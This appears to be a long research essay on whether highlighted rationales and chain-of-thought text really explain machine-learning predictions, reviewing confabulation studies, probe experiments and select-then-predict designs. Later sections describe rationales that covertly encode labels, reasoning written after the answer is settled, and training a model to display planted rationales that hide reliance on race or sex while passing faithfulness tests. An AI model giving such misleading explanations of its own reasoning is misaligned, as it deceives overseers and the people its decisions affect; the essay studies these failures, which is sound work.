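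Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the real hint had not.

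Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by judging which factor would be a plausible cause, not by consulting a memory of how they reached it. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause happens to be plausible, which Nisbett and Wilson call the "incidentally correct" use of a causal theory. This is much like the selector with the list of adjectives. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, so the studies do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add, though, that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

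In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but they found no experimental programme that continued its work. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments on "choice blindness", which come close to a pure case of explaining from the output alone. Participants choose the more attractive of two faces and then justify their choice. In some trials, the experimenter shows them the face they rejected as if they had picked it, and they explain why it is more attractive. Whatever they cite cannot have caused them to choose that face, because they did not choose it. POST-EXP can likewise supply a rationale for a label that the classifier did not give.

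*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, the stocking study shows that people fail to report a cause of their decision, but introspection was never meant to reveal such causes. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does not help anyone who asked the shopper why she chose the pair on the right, because that was a question about causes.

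Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found more accurate self-reports when they studied choices whose likely causes were visible to participants. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. The correlations stayed high when the researchers left out participants who had relied on a single attribute.

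To find out whether the participants were merely inferring their weights, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants. The observers had only X and Y, and the participants seem to have had something more. So a person's explanation can be connected to some causes of a decision, such as the size of a home, but not to others, such as where a pair of stockings lay on a table.

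### The critics of post-hoc explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that humans can offer only post-hoc explanations, and that people's decisions and their explanations may come from distinct processes. He still considers such explanations useful. They let people interpret an opaque model without giving up accuracy, and a diagnostic program that shows similar past cases may help a doctor even if those cases don't reveal how the program works.

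Lipton worries that an explanation optimised to satisfy its audience may be plausible but misleading. He describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, describes the strategy in words. That training does not reward the second model for describing the first accurately. He compares this to college admissions, where officials attribute decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis is often race or gender.

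Rudin (2018) takes a more severe view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that "explanations must be wrong." She reasons that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, she adds, nobody can know whether to trust it in a given case. She advises using models that people can understand directly, and argues that these are often just as accurate when the data is well structured.

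Rudin's argument works for explanations as she defines them, as separate models that should replicate most of a black box's behaviour. It does not work for claims about one prediction, which can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "With 'dreadful' in place of 'wonderful', the output would have been 0" leaves out most of the rule but is entirely true of f and the original review.

Rudin's more troubling example is a wrong explanation of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model can reproduce the scores quite well by using race even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that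 COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and the name is fair for a model that does no more than match the outputs.

She also shows two heat maps for a picture of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Each may accurately show where the network responds, but neither explains why it predicted one label rather than the other. Researchers who show only the map for the correct label conceal this problem.

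In *Position: In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) argues that we already accept this situation with human experts, whose attention often diverges from the reasoning they report but whose judgement we trust because it is reliable. However, a doctor's record of correct diagnoses gives us reason to trust her next diagnosis, but not her account of how she reached it. Oh also requires people to test the explanation methods themselves and excludes those that do no better than random attribution, which brings his position closer to that of the critics.

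### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, try to measure how far an explanation method works backwards from the output. They call this *explanatory inversion*. They write a method's scores for the features as

a = f_E(M(x), x),

where x is the input, M(x) is the model's output and f_E is the method's internal procedure. Inversion is greatest when the scores do not respond to the input (‖∂a/∂x‖ ≈ 0) and least when they do not respond to the output (‖∂a/∂M(x)‖ ≈ 0).

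The first half of this definition identifies a real fault. A method that gives the same scores to every positive review, whatever its words, is not explaining any particular prediction. The second half is a mistake, because explaining a given output requires knowing it. Occlusion, one of the methods they test, scores feature j as M(x) − M(x⁻ʲ), where x⁻ʲ is the input with that feature hidden. The score measures a change from M(x), so under this definition occlusion can never be free of inversion.

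To put a number on inversion, Tan and colleagues combine two scores. *Reliance* is the correlation ρ between changes in a feature's score and changes in the output when someone perturbs that feature, averaged over features and inputs:

R = average of ρ(Δaⱼ, ΔMⱼ).

*Faithfulness* weights each feature's actual effect on the output by the score that the method gave it, again averaged over inputs:

F = average of Σⱼ aⱼ |M(x) − M(x⁻ʲ)| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

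The inversion score is then IS = √((R² + (1 − F)²)/2), where 0 is ideal and 1 is pure inversion.

A small model shows how correct scores can be rated badly. Let M(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂, let both inputs be 1, and hide a feature by setting it to 0. Occlusion gives the features scores of 0.6 and 0.3, which are exactly their effects. If x₁ rises a little, its score and the output rise by the same amount, and the same is true of x₂, so the correlation is 1 and reliance is at its worst. Faithfulness is (0.36 + 0.09)/0.9 = 0.5. The inversion score is 0.79, even though the feature scores contain no error. Giving all the credit to x₁ and none to x₂ would be false, but it would raise faithfulness to 0.6.

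Tan and colleagues are also inconsistent about which direction of R is bad. They link a higher R to less inversion in the text below their formula, but treat a higher R as worse in the inversion score and the results. In an appendix they redefine R as one *minus* the correlation. That version would give the small model a more sensible reliance of 0, but it measures whether the scores track the features' effects, not whether the scores depend on the output. There is a similar problem in their proof that the inversion score captures the definition, where they conclude that more sensitivity to the input means more inversion, although by the definition it means less.

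Their main experiment adds a misleading feature at test time, after training is over:

x̃ = ψM(x) + ε,

where ψ sets how strongly the feature follows the output and ε is random noise. In practice, they put a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every image labelled "square", and the word "peach" in 95% of the sentences with a positive label, which in this task were those containing "apple" or "banana". A good method should ignore the addition. With the pixel, occlusion's average inversion score on the images rose from 45.6% to 58.4%.

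It is not clear that this shows explanations working backwards. Occlusion covers parts of a single image and reruns the network, so it has no information about which pixels accompany squares across the test set. It can give the corner pixel a high score only if covering that pixel changes the network's output. Tan and colleagues reason that the added pixel cannot affect predictions because the network never trained on it. But the network still receives the pixel as input and may well respond to it, in which case occlusion is correct to highlight it.

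The proposed repair, Reproduce-by-Poking, perturbs each feature slightly in ways that leave the prediction unchanged, and recomputes the scores. It then divides each feature's original score aⱼ by 1 + λδⱼ, where δⱼ is the average change in that score and λ sets the size of the penalty. This shrinks unstable scores, but a feature with no effect on the prediction would keep its score if that score were steady.

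They report that the repair reduces inversion by 1.8% on average. This figure measures how much the repair shrinks the increase in the inversion score caused by the misleading feature. The average reduction was 0.95 percentage points for tabular data, 2.19 for images and 2.39 for text. In four of the fifteen combinations of model and method, the increase was larger with the repair than without it.

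The most informative result comes from the tables and does not depend on the idea of inversion. Tan and colleagues generated this data themselves, so they knew that only two of the six features mattered and could compare each method's scores with the truth. The repair brought the scores closer to the truth in all eight combinations of model and method, with and without the misleading feature, by 1.6 to 6.8 percentage points on a measure of similarity.

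## Conditions under which the selector has no influence on the decision

Under post-hoc selection, the prediction is Y = f(X) and the rationale is R = s(X, Y). The intervention do(R = r) replaces only the equation for R, and R does not appear in the equation for Y, so the prediction stays where it was. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a selector is "non-causal". For a given input x,

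Y under do(R = r) = f(x), for every possible rationale r.

"Every" includes rationales the selector would never choose, such as a blank one. In a select-then-predict model, the same intervention gives p(r), which can vary with r.

The conclusion follows directly from the equations, so the proof is one line long. Whether a real system satisfies those equations is an empirical question that depends on five conditions, each of which can fail.

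If the classifier chooses its output partly at random, the claim becomes one about probabilities: P(Y | x, do(R = r)) = P(Y | x). The "do" matters here. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, study language models that judge which of two summaries is better. They formalise a faithful explanation as one for which

P(ranking | evidence, explanation) = P(ranking | evidence).

Suppose a judge ranks two equally good summaries at random and then writes a justification of the ranking. The justification had no influence on the ranking, but anyone who reads it can tell what the ranking was. The left side is therefore 1 or 0 while the right side is 1/2, so the equation fails, although the version with "do" holds.

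Intervening on R also misses any influence the selector had before the classifier was finished. To capture that, we need do(S = s′), which replaces the selector from the start and reruns everything, including training.

### No path from the selection to the output

At run time, the prediction must not depend on anything the selector produces. A developer can check this by reading the computation graph, the record of which quantities the program computes from which others. The pathology classifier with an added selector meets this condition because the classifier receives the full slide directly.

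Proof-Before-Preference, Tapwal and colleagues' remedy for unfaithful judges, is designed so that the selected passages can influence the decision. The judge writes notes on each summary with quoted passages, the program locks the notes, and the judge then scores the summaries from the notes alone. A user who sees only the ranking and some quotations could not tell this system from one that ranks first and looks for quotations afterwards.

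An arrow in the graph means only that influence is possible. A missing arrow is better evidence that there is no influence, but graphs usually leave out the hardware. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why this omission can matter. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition. A selector that sends hundreds of masked texts to a shared server could therefore, in principle, alter the prediction for another user's document. The effect would rarely matter unless two labels were nearly tied.

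A more direct check is to replace the selector with one that picks words at random, then rerun the system with the same input and random seed. If the classifier is deterministic, a single changed prediction refutes the claim that the selector has no influence on the decision. One changed prediction is not enough if the classifier is a language model on a shared server, because its answers can vary between identical runs even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable next token.

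The test then needs a baseline. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) provides a suitable design, although it addresses a different question, whether relabelling or reordering the options changes a model's answer. It counts only the changes beyond those that occur when the same prompt is repeated. In one comparison, 11 answers changed but the number of correct answers did not, because five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. A swap test should therefore compare individual predictions as well as overall accuracy.

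If swapping the selector leaves the prediction unchanged, that result applies only to the inputs and selectors tested. Swapping the selector after training also does not remove any influence the original selector had on the classifier's weights.

### Weights fixed before the selector's training

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, trained a neural network together with simple local models that they call witnesses. Near each input, a witness imitates the network as closely as it can, and training then pushes the network to reduce the remaining gap. In outline, the network minimises

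prediction error + λ × (average gap between the network and its best witness),

where λ sets how much the gap counts. Once training is over, a witness can run after the prediction and have no effect on it. But the network has already adapted to being explained in a particular way. *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling* (2018), which uses a similar game, notes that a different family of explainers leads to a different outcome. For such a network do(R = r) changes nothing, whereas do(S = s′) can change the prediction.

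Training on written reasons can have the same effect. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a small language model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One version wrote only the verdict, and another wrote the verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The verdict comes first, so the reason cannot affect it at run time. Yet training with reasons raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Training with a content-free sentence of the same length did not help, so the gain came from the content of the reasons.

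The gain from such rationales may not have come from their logic. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wadhwa and others in which most of the gain survived when the researchers shuffled the words. Training on rationales also doesn't always help. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several methods and found only one that consistently beat training on labels alone. Whether rationales help or hurt doesn't matter for the present question, since a classifier that gets worse because of them, as the pathology classifier did in joint training, has also been influenced by them.

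If the classifier was trained before the selector, comparing its weights byte by byte before and after the selector's training shows whether that training changed it. If the two were trained together, there are no earlier weights to compare, so the check requires training a second classifier without the selector. But two training runs differ anyway because of their random seeds. Alderete and colleagues used up to 15 seeds per configuration. They cite a simulation in which comparing one run of each method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real ones.

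Comparing weights also misses the selector's influence through people. Jacovi and Goldberg list debugging among the uses of highlights. A developer sees that the model relied on the wrong words and fixes the model. The selector has then partly influenced the repaired model's weights, even if they never change again. Jacovi and Goldberg's own predictor is a milder case. They fine-tuned it partly on inputs with random highlights so that it could handle masked text. Its weights depend on their plan to use highlights, but not on which words any selector picks.

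### No retries, abstentions or choice among outputs

A selector that cannot change any single prediction may still determine which prediction the user receives. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose this deliberately. They think a system should withhold a prediction that it cannot explain well. With f for the classifier, e for the explainer and φ for a score of the explanation's quality, their system m works as follows:

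m(x) = abstain, if φ(x, f, e) < τ
m(x) = (f(x), e(f, x)), otherwise.

The threshold τ sets how often the system abstains. The explainer has no influence on the classifier's output f(x), but it has a large influence on the system's output m(x), because replacing a good explanation with a bad one can turn m(x) into an abstention.

This also differs from withholding uncertain predictions. Using data about whether people were asleep or awake, Stradiotti and colleagues tested how well different scores rank good explanations above poor ones. Their method ranked a random pair correctly 77% of the time, while the classifier's confidence did so 24% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The quality labels were partly simulated, but under those labels, confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

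Retry loops can do more than withhold an answer. Suppose a classifier that samples its output returns "positive" for some review 60% of the time and "negative" 40% of the time. A program checks each rationale and reruns the classifier if the rationale fails. Positive rationales pass half the time and negative ones pass 90% of the time. The chance that the user sees "positive" is then

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 45%.

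The label that was more likely is now the less likely one, although no rationale affected any run of the classifier. If the program had kept the first prediction and run the selector again for another rationale, as in predict-select-verify, that label's probability would have stayed at 60%.

Logging every run, including discarded ones, reveals retries. But a log without retries doesn't prove that the selector has no influence on the decision. That claim covers every possible rationale, while the log contains only those that occurred, so a retry rule that has never been triggered still gives the selector a way to influence the decision. The log also omits cases where a user dislikes an explanation and presses "regenerate".

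### The classifier's output, not a person's decision

Often the decision that people care about is not the classifier's. A loan officer sees "decline" with the applicant's postcode highlighted, finds this objectionable and approves the loan. If D is the officer's decision, the graph is

```
input → prediction → D
rationale → D
```

with the rationale chosen as before. Changing the highlight to "income" leaves the prediction at "decline" but might well change D. The selector is then one of the causes of the loan, whether or not the postcode had anything to do with the prediction.

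Many highlights are meant to influence how people use a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an "advice" use, in which readers trust the model more or less depending on whether the highlight matches what they think should matter. Stradiotti and colleagues warn that poor explanations can persuade people to accept wrong predictions. When an organisation calls its selector non-causal and also says that a human makes the final decision, it probably means only that the selector does not affect the classifier's prediction. The selector may still affect the human's decision.

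The swap test also works when people are part of the system. The experimenter shows reviewers the same cases and predictions with randomly assigned rationales, then compares their decisions. Because nobody can judge the same case twice without remembering the first time, the comparison has to be between groups of reviewers. It can therefore show an average effect, but not whether the rationale swayed a particular officer on a particular application.

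### One language model writing both answer and rationale

When a language model produces both the label and the rationale, no separate selector exists to swap or freeze. The model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes *predict-then-explain* systems from *explain-then-predict* ones. With y for the answer and z for the explanation, their probabilities factor as

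predict-then-explain: P(y | x) × P(z | x, y)
explain-then-predict: P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

When a model gives its answer before its rationale, the text of the rationale cannot influence the answer, but the prospect of writing one might. For example, a model that must quote evidence for its label may favour labels for which there is something to quote over "not enough information". Selecting the rationale has no influence on the answer only if the model settled the answer before writing the rationale and no plan for the rationale shaped that answer.

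The obvious check is to compare a model's answers with and without a rationale. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with survey questions about affordable housing. Three models answered matched prompts in three formats, which gave 360 comparisons per model for each format with an explanation. The figures are the share of answers with an explanation that matched the answer given alone.

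| Model | Answer, then explanation | Explanation, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Explaining first clearly affected Gemma's answers. More than a third of them changed, all towards less support for the housing. Phi's results are harder to interpret. A fifth of its answers changed, in both directions, even when the explanation came after the answer, which looks like noise. The runs were independent and the models sampled their answers, so comparing repeated answer-only runs would have shown whether it was noise, but the design didn't include any.

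*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) comes closer to testing rationales in the sense used here, because its models had to quote passages from the input. On questions about clinical trials, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 87.0% when it had to give quotations after the label, and Gemini 1.5's rose from 76.7% to 83.9%. Both models also improved on a set of health claims but changed little on the other three datasets. The quotations could not have affected the labels, because the models produced them afterward. If the gains are not noise, they came from the prompt, either from the request for evidence or from the worked examples that went with it.

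#### Answers settled before the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. To test whether the answer was already determined, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations at an earlier point.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict five small models' answers to four kinds of yes/no question, just before the reasoning began. The probes were almost perfect on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, with AUCs of at least 0.988. On logical deduction, where most of the models benefited from reasoning, the AUCs ranged from 0.688 to 0.878. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which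 suggests that the models mostly did not need it.

But when they substituted reasoning with a mistake in it, more than half of the answers about anachronisms, which the probes could predict almost perfectly, changed in every model. So an answer can be predictable in advance and stay the same when the reasoning is removed, yet still depend on the content of the reasoning. Under the definition with "every possible rationale", that reasoning is not idle. As with Suzy and Billy's rocks, the fact that the model would have reached the answer anyway does not prove that the reasoning played no part when it was there.

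Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's direction, which often flipped the answer. One model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. They take the flips as evidence that the direction represents an answer the model has already committed to. However, they kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, so some of the effect may have come from the reasoning itself. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report similar results for decisions about whether to call a software tool. Their probe could sometimes predict the decision before the first word of reasoning, and pushing the activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision.

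The difficulty of the question seems to matter. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, probes could read the final answer long before the text revealed it, and stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy. On hard science questions, stopping early saved at most 30%, and the researchers describe the reasoning there as genuine.

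A probe may also detect something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model about to write a candidate answer must represent that candidate, whether or not it will choose it. In correct solutions to an artificial puzzle, they probed the token just before the text first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate, and they could not determine why. Their objection has less force against Cox and colleagues, who probed before the reasoning started, when the answer was not about to appear. But it makes an early readout from the middle of a text weak evidence that the model has settled on an answer.

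A more direct test is to intervene on the reasoning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) gave twelve open models a flawed line of reasoning as the start of their own, with the question unchanged, and classified 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. Most of these failures were inconsistencies between the reasoning and the answer, so the figure does not measure how often the reasoning had no influence on the answer. The test for causal influence also counts a change in the later reasoning, even if the answer stays the same. It requires editing the model's reasoning text, which companies that sell closed models often prevent users from doing.

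None of these checks can rule out that the model planned for the rationale when it chose its answer. The model may reach the same answer in different ways with and without a rationale, and a probe may miss a plan that exists. It is simpler to make such a plan impossible. An experimenter can request the answer in a session that never mentions a rationale, save it, and request the rationale in a separate session. Any remaining influence on the answer must then come from training.

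### An idle selector can still be right or wrong

A program that highlights three words at random, on a computer with no connection to the classifier, meets all five conditions. Meeting them shows only that the selection has no influence on the prediction, not whether the selected features caused it. Conversely, a selector trained together with the classifier fails the condition on weights but may still describe the classifier accurately.

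## Why a rationale that causes the prediction may still not explain it

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the rationale, so the prediction is Y = p(R) and depends on what the selector chooses. Many researchers have therefore seen this design as the solution to the problems of post-hoc selection. If a predictor receives only three words, it seems that those words must explain its prediction.

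### How the two parts learn

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, tried the design on beer reviews whose authors had rated look, smell and other aspects separately. For a five-star look, the selector should find a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody had marked such phrases in the training data. The model had only the ratings to learn from, and training minimised the average of

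(p(R) − y)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of breaks),

where y is the reviewer's rating and a break is any point where selected text gives way to unselected text or the reverse. The squared term rewards rationales from which the predictor can recover the rating, and the penalties keep them short and in phrases. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the look rating, 96% of those words came from sentences about the beer's look. A rival method based on attention weights managed 81%.

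Joint training is unstable because each word is either kept or dropped, which leaves the selector without a smooth gradient to follow. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) avoids joint training with a system called FRESH. A support model first learns to predict labels from full texts. An extractor then keeps the words that an attribution method rates as most important to the support model, and a new classifier learns to predict labels from these extracts alone. The attribution method may misidentify which words mattered to the support model, but Jain and colleagues still call the extracts faithful "by construction" because the final classifier receives no other text.

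Later papers call this guarantee "certification of exclusion", meaning that words outside the rationale contribute nothing to the prediction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* adds that the design ensures the selected words "were responsible for the classification".

Both statements claim too much. The unselected words never reach the predictor, but they do reach the selector. The prediction is p(s(X)), so changing an unselected word can change the selection and, through it, the prediction. Changing unselected words is guaranteed to leave the prediction unchanged only if the selection stays the same.

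### A classifier hidden in the selector

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how a rationale can cause a prediction without explaining it. In its example, the selector contains an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text. If this classifier returns "positive", the selector passes the first word of the text to the predictor, and if it returns "negative", the first two words. The predictor learns to tell the two classes apart by counting the words it receives.

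Suppose the hidden classifier is the small one, f, and the text is "My day was great and the movie was wonderful. That is it." The predictor receives "My" and returns 1. If the text had said "dreadful" instead of "wonderful", the predictor would have received "My day" and returned 0.

The guarantee holds here, since the predictor received only the word "My". The rationale is also a cause of the prediction, because do(R = "My day") changes the output to 0. But the word "My" itself had no influence, since the predictor would still have counted one word with "Your" in its place. The word that did make the difference, "wonderful", is not in the rationale. So the selection influenced the output while the selected feature did not, which is the reverse of what happens when a post-hoc selector correctly highlights "wonderful".

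Similarly, when a jury foreman says "guilty", that word causes the judge to pass sentence, and a different word would have had a different result. But the word does not explain why the court found the defendant guilty.

The trick is easy to disguise. Zheng and colleagues suggest a selector that passes on the three most positive words when the hidden classifier returns "positive", and the three most negative when it returns "negative". They then suggest training a single network to imitate the hidden classifier and selector together, so that anyone inspecting the model would find no separate classifier. The highlights would look sensible even though the decision came from a network that read the whole text.

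### Why training can produce codes

Few people would build such a selector on purpose, but ordinary training can produce one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain*, found a case with L2X, a 2018 method that trains a selector and a predictor together. They trained it to classify handwritten digits and looked for the smallest number of pixels that kept its accuracy within 5% of that of a network given the full image. A single selected pixel was enough for L2X to name the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the full-image network.

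No single pixel's brightness can distinguish ten digits, so the information was in which pixel the selector chose. Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a predictor that couldn't have learned the selector's code because it was trained on randomly masked digits. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

They also proved that this behavior is optimal under the training objective. Suppose that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the objective penalizes every selected feature. Then the best solution never selects more than one feature. The proof assigns each class its own pixel. The selector works out the class from the full image and selects that class's pixel, and the predictor maps the pixel back to the class. The predictions are then perfect, so selecting more pixels would only increase the penalty. When the input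 does not fully determine the label, the selector can use different combinations of features to represent different probabilities, and with D features there are 2ᴰ combinations.

A second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter. In the classifier f, the last sentence of the review, c, is such a feature. A selector can read c and pass on a when c is 1, or b when c is 0, and the predictor then returns the value it receives. Together they make no mistakes, but the rationale never includes c. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favors solutions of this kind whenever the label depends on such a branching rule. In three simulated datasets with a branching feature, L2X selected that feature for between 24% and 62% of inputs, although it was relevant to every one. Jethani and colleagues suggest that a hospital's explanations could likewise omit troponin,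 a blood marker of heart injury, if its level determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk.

These results describe the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. L2X sometimes selected the branching feature for a different reason. Its objective limits the number of features instead of penalizing each one, so when the limit is high enough, it can include that feature without a penalty.

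### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. It might signal the class through the number or position of the highlighted words, or through a convention such as highlighting commas for one class and periods for another. A class can even go without a signal, if the predictor outputs it by default when there is no evidence for any other class.

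Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in real models by training a separate network to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, which is the string of ones and zeros without the words. The table gives the share of correct predictions for Lei and colleagues' design and for FRESH.

| Data | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
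| AG News (topics of news items) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

The masks clearly carry some information about the decisions, but Jacovi and Goldberg admit that this does not prove the predictors used it. The information could also be there without the selector deliberately encoding the decision. If angry reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, a selector that simply highlights the verdict will mark the ends of negative reviews more often than the ends of positive ones. All of the figures are well below L2X's 96%, so if these models used a code, they probably relied on the words as well.

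Their other failure, the *dominant selector*, does not require a code. The selector determines the label from one piece of evidence but passes on another. Their film review about Iran is an example. The hypothetical selector has learned to imitate the highlights that people make, and people avoid citing "Iran" as a reason to dislike a film. But in the training data, "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, because reviewers also write "not disappointed". So the selector computes "negative" from "Iran" and passes on "disappointed".

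Suppose that 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but the selector passes the word on only when it has already classified the review as negative, and it is right 90% of the time. Then 90% of the reviews from which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative. The predictor can therefore rely on the word, but the word is strong evidence only because of the selector's earlier decision, which the reader cannot see.

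This is harder to detect than a Trojan because "disappointed" has its ordinary meaning and may affect the prediction. The rationale suggests that the model merely gave one word too much weight, when it actually rated the film lower for being about Iran. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder, from which a selector passes only the word "nice" to the predictor. A customer cannot tell from this highlight whether the product's sturdiness affected the prediction.

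### Later evidence

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can see how a selector chooses, which would let them spot a hidden decision. They took sentences from film reviews, replaced one noun, verb or adjective with a near-synonym, such as "narrative" for "story", and kept only the cases in which the model's prediction stayed the same. These changes altered the rationale in 33.5% of cases for one of their two models and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, over 70% of the alterations occurred at words other than the one replaced.

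They then showed graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning ten examples of a model's selections and asked them to match further rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, when guessing would give about 40.

This is good evidence that people did not understand these selectors, but weak evidence of a hidden code, because a selector can be unstable without one. If a sentence contains two phrases that are each enough to determine the label, a trivial change may switch the selection from one to the other.

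Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that selectors can create misleading patterns even in clean data. If the selector happens to pick full stops from positive beer reviews more often than from negative ones, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as praise, even though it is unrelated to whether the beer is good. This makes the selector more likely to pick full stops. In one review, which they say they cherry-picked, the whole rationale is a single full stop.

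In their main demonstration, the selector picked a random 10% of each review, and a predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same selections, so they can't have contained much real sentiment. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. It had probably memorised chance patterns in the training set, which is a different fault from reading a code that works on any text. Their attack is more convincing because a second selector, trained to find words that would make the predictor return the *wrong* label, succeeded very often against the standard model.

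The clearest recent evidence comes from graph neural networks, which classify structures made of linked nodes, such as molecules. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) generated graphs of red and blue nodes, with the label depending on which colour was more common. Every graph also contained one green and one violet node, so their presence could not help predict the label. Yet a selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the classifier the green node for one label and the violet node for the other. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for five published designs, a solution of this kind achieves the lowest possible expected loss.

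Two of the three designs trained in the ordinary way did highlight green and violet nodes, with accuracies of 98% or more, although one of them had its maximum rationale size cut from 50% of the nodes to 1%. On images of digits, one design correctly marked the digit while another marked the background. Ordinary training therefore sometimes produces such rationales, and the developer has little control over whether it does.

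A dishonest developer can train a model to give a rationale of the developer's choosing. Azzolin and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the chosen rationale. One model trained this way highlighted background pixels and still classified 93.8% of digits correctly, against 94.7% without the manipulation. A company could use this method to hide a model's reliance on race or sex while truthfully saying that the predictor sees only the highlighted features. On the red and blue graphs, one standard test of faithfulness rejected no more than 3% of the planted rationales.

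### Changing what each part learns from

Training FRESH's parts separately does not prevent a private code, because the final classifier still learns from the extractor's own selections. If those selections happen to follow the label, the classifier can pick up the pattern. The masks from FRESH did carry some information about the classifier's decisions.

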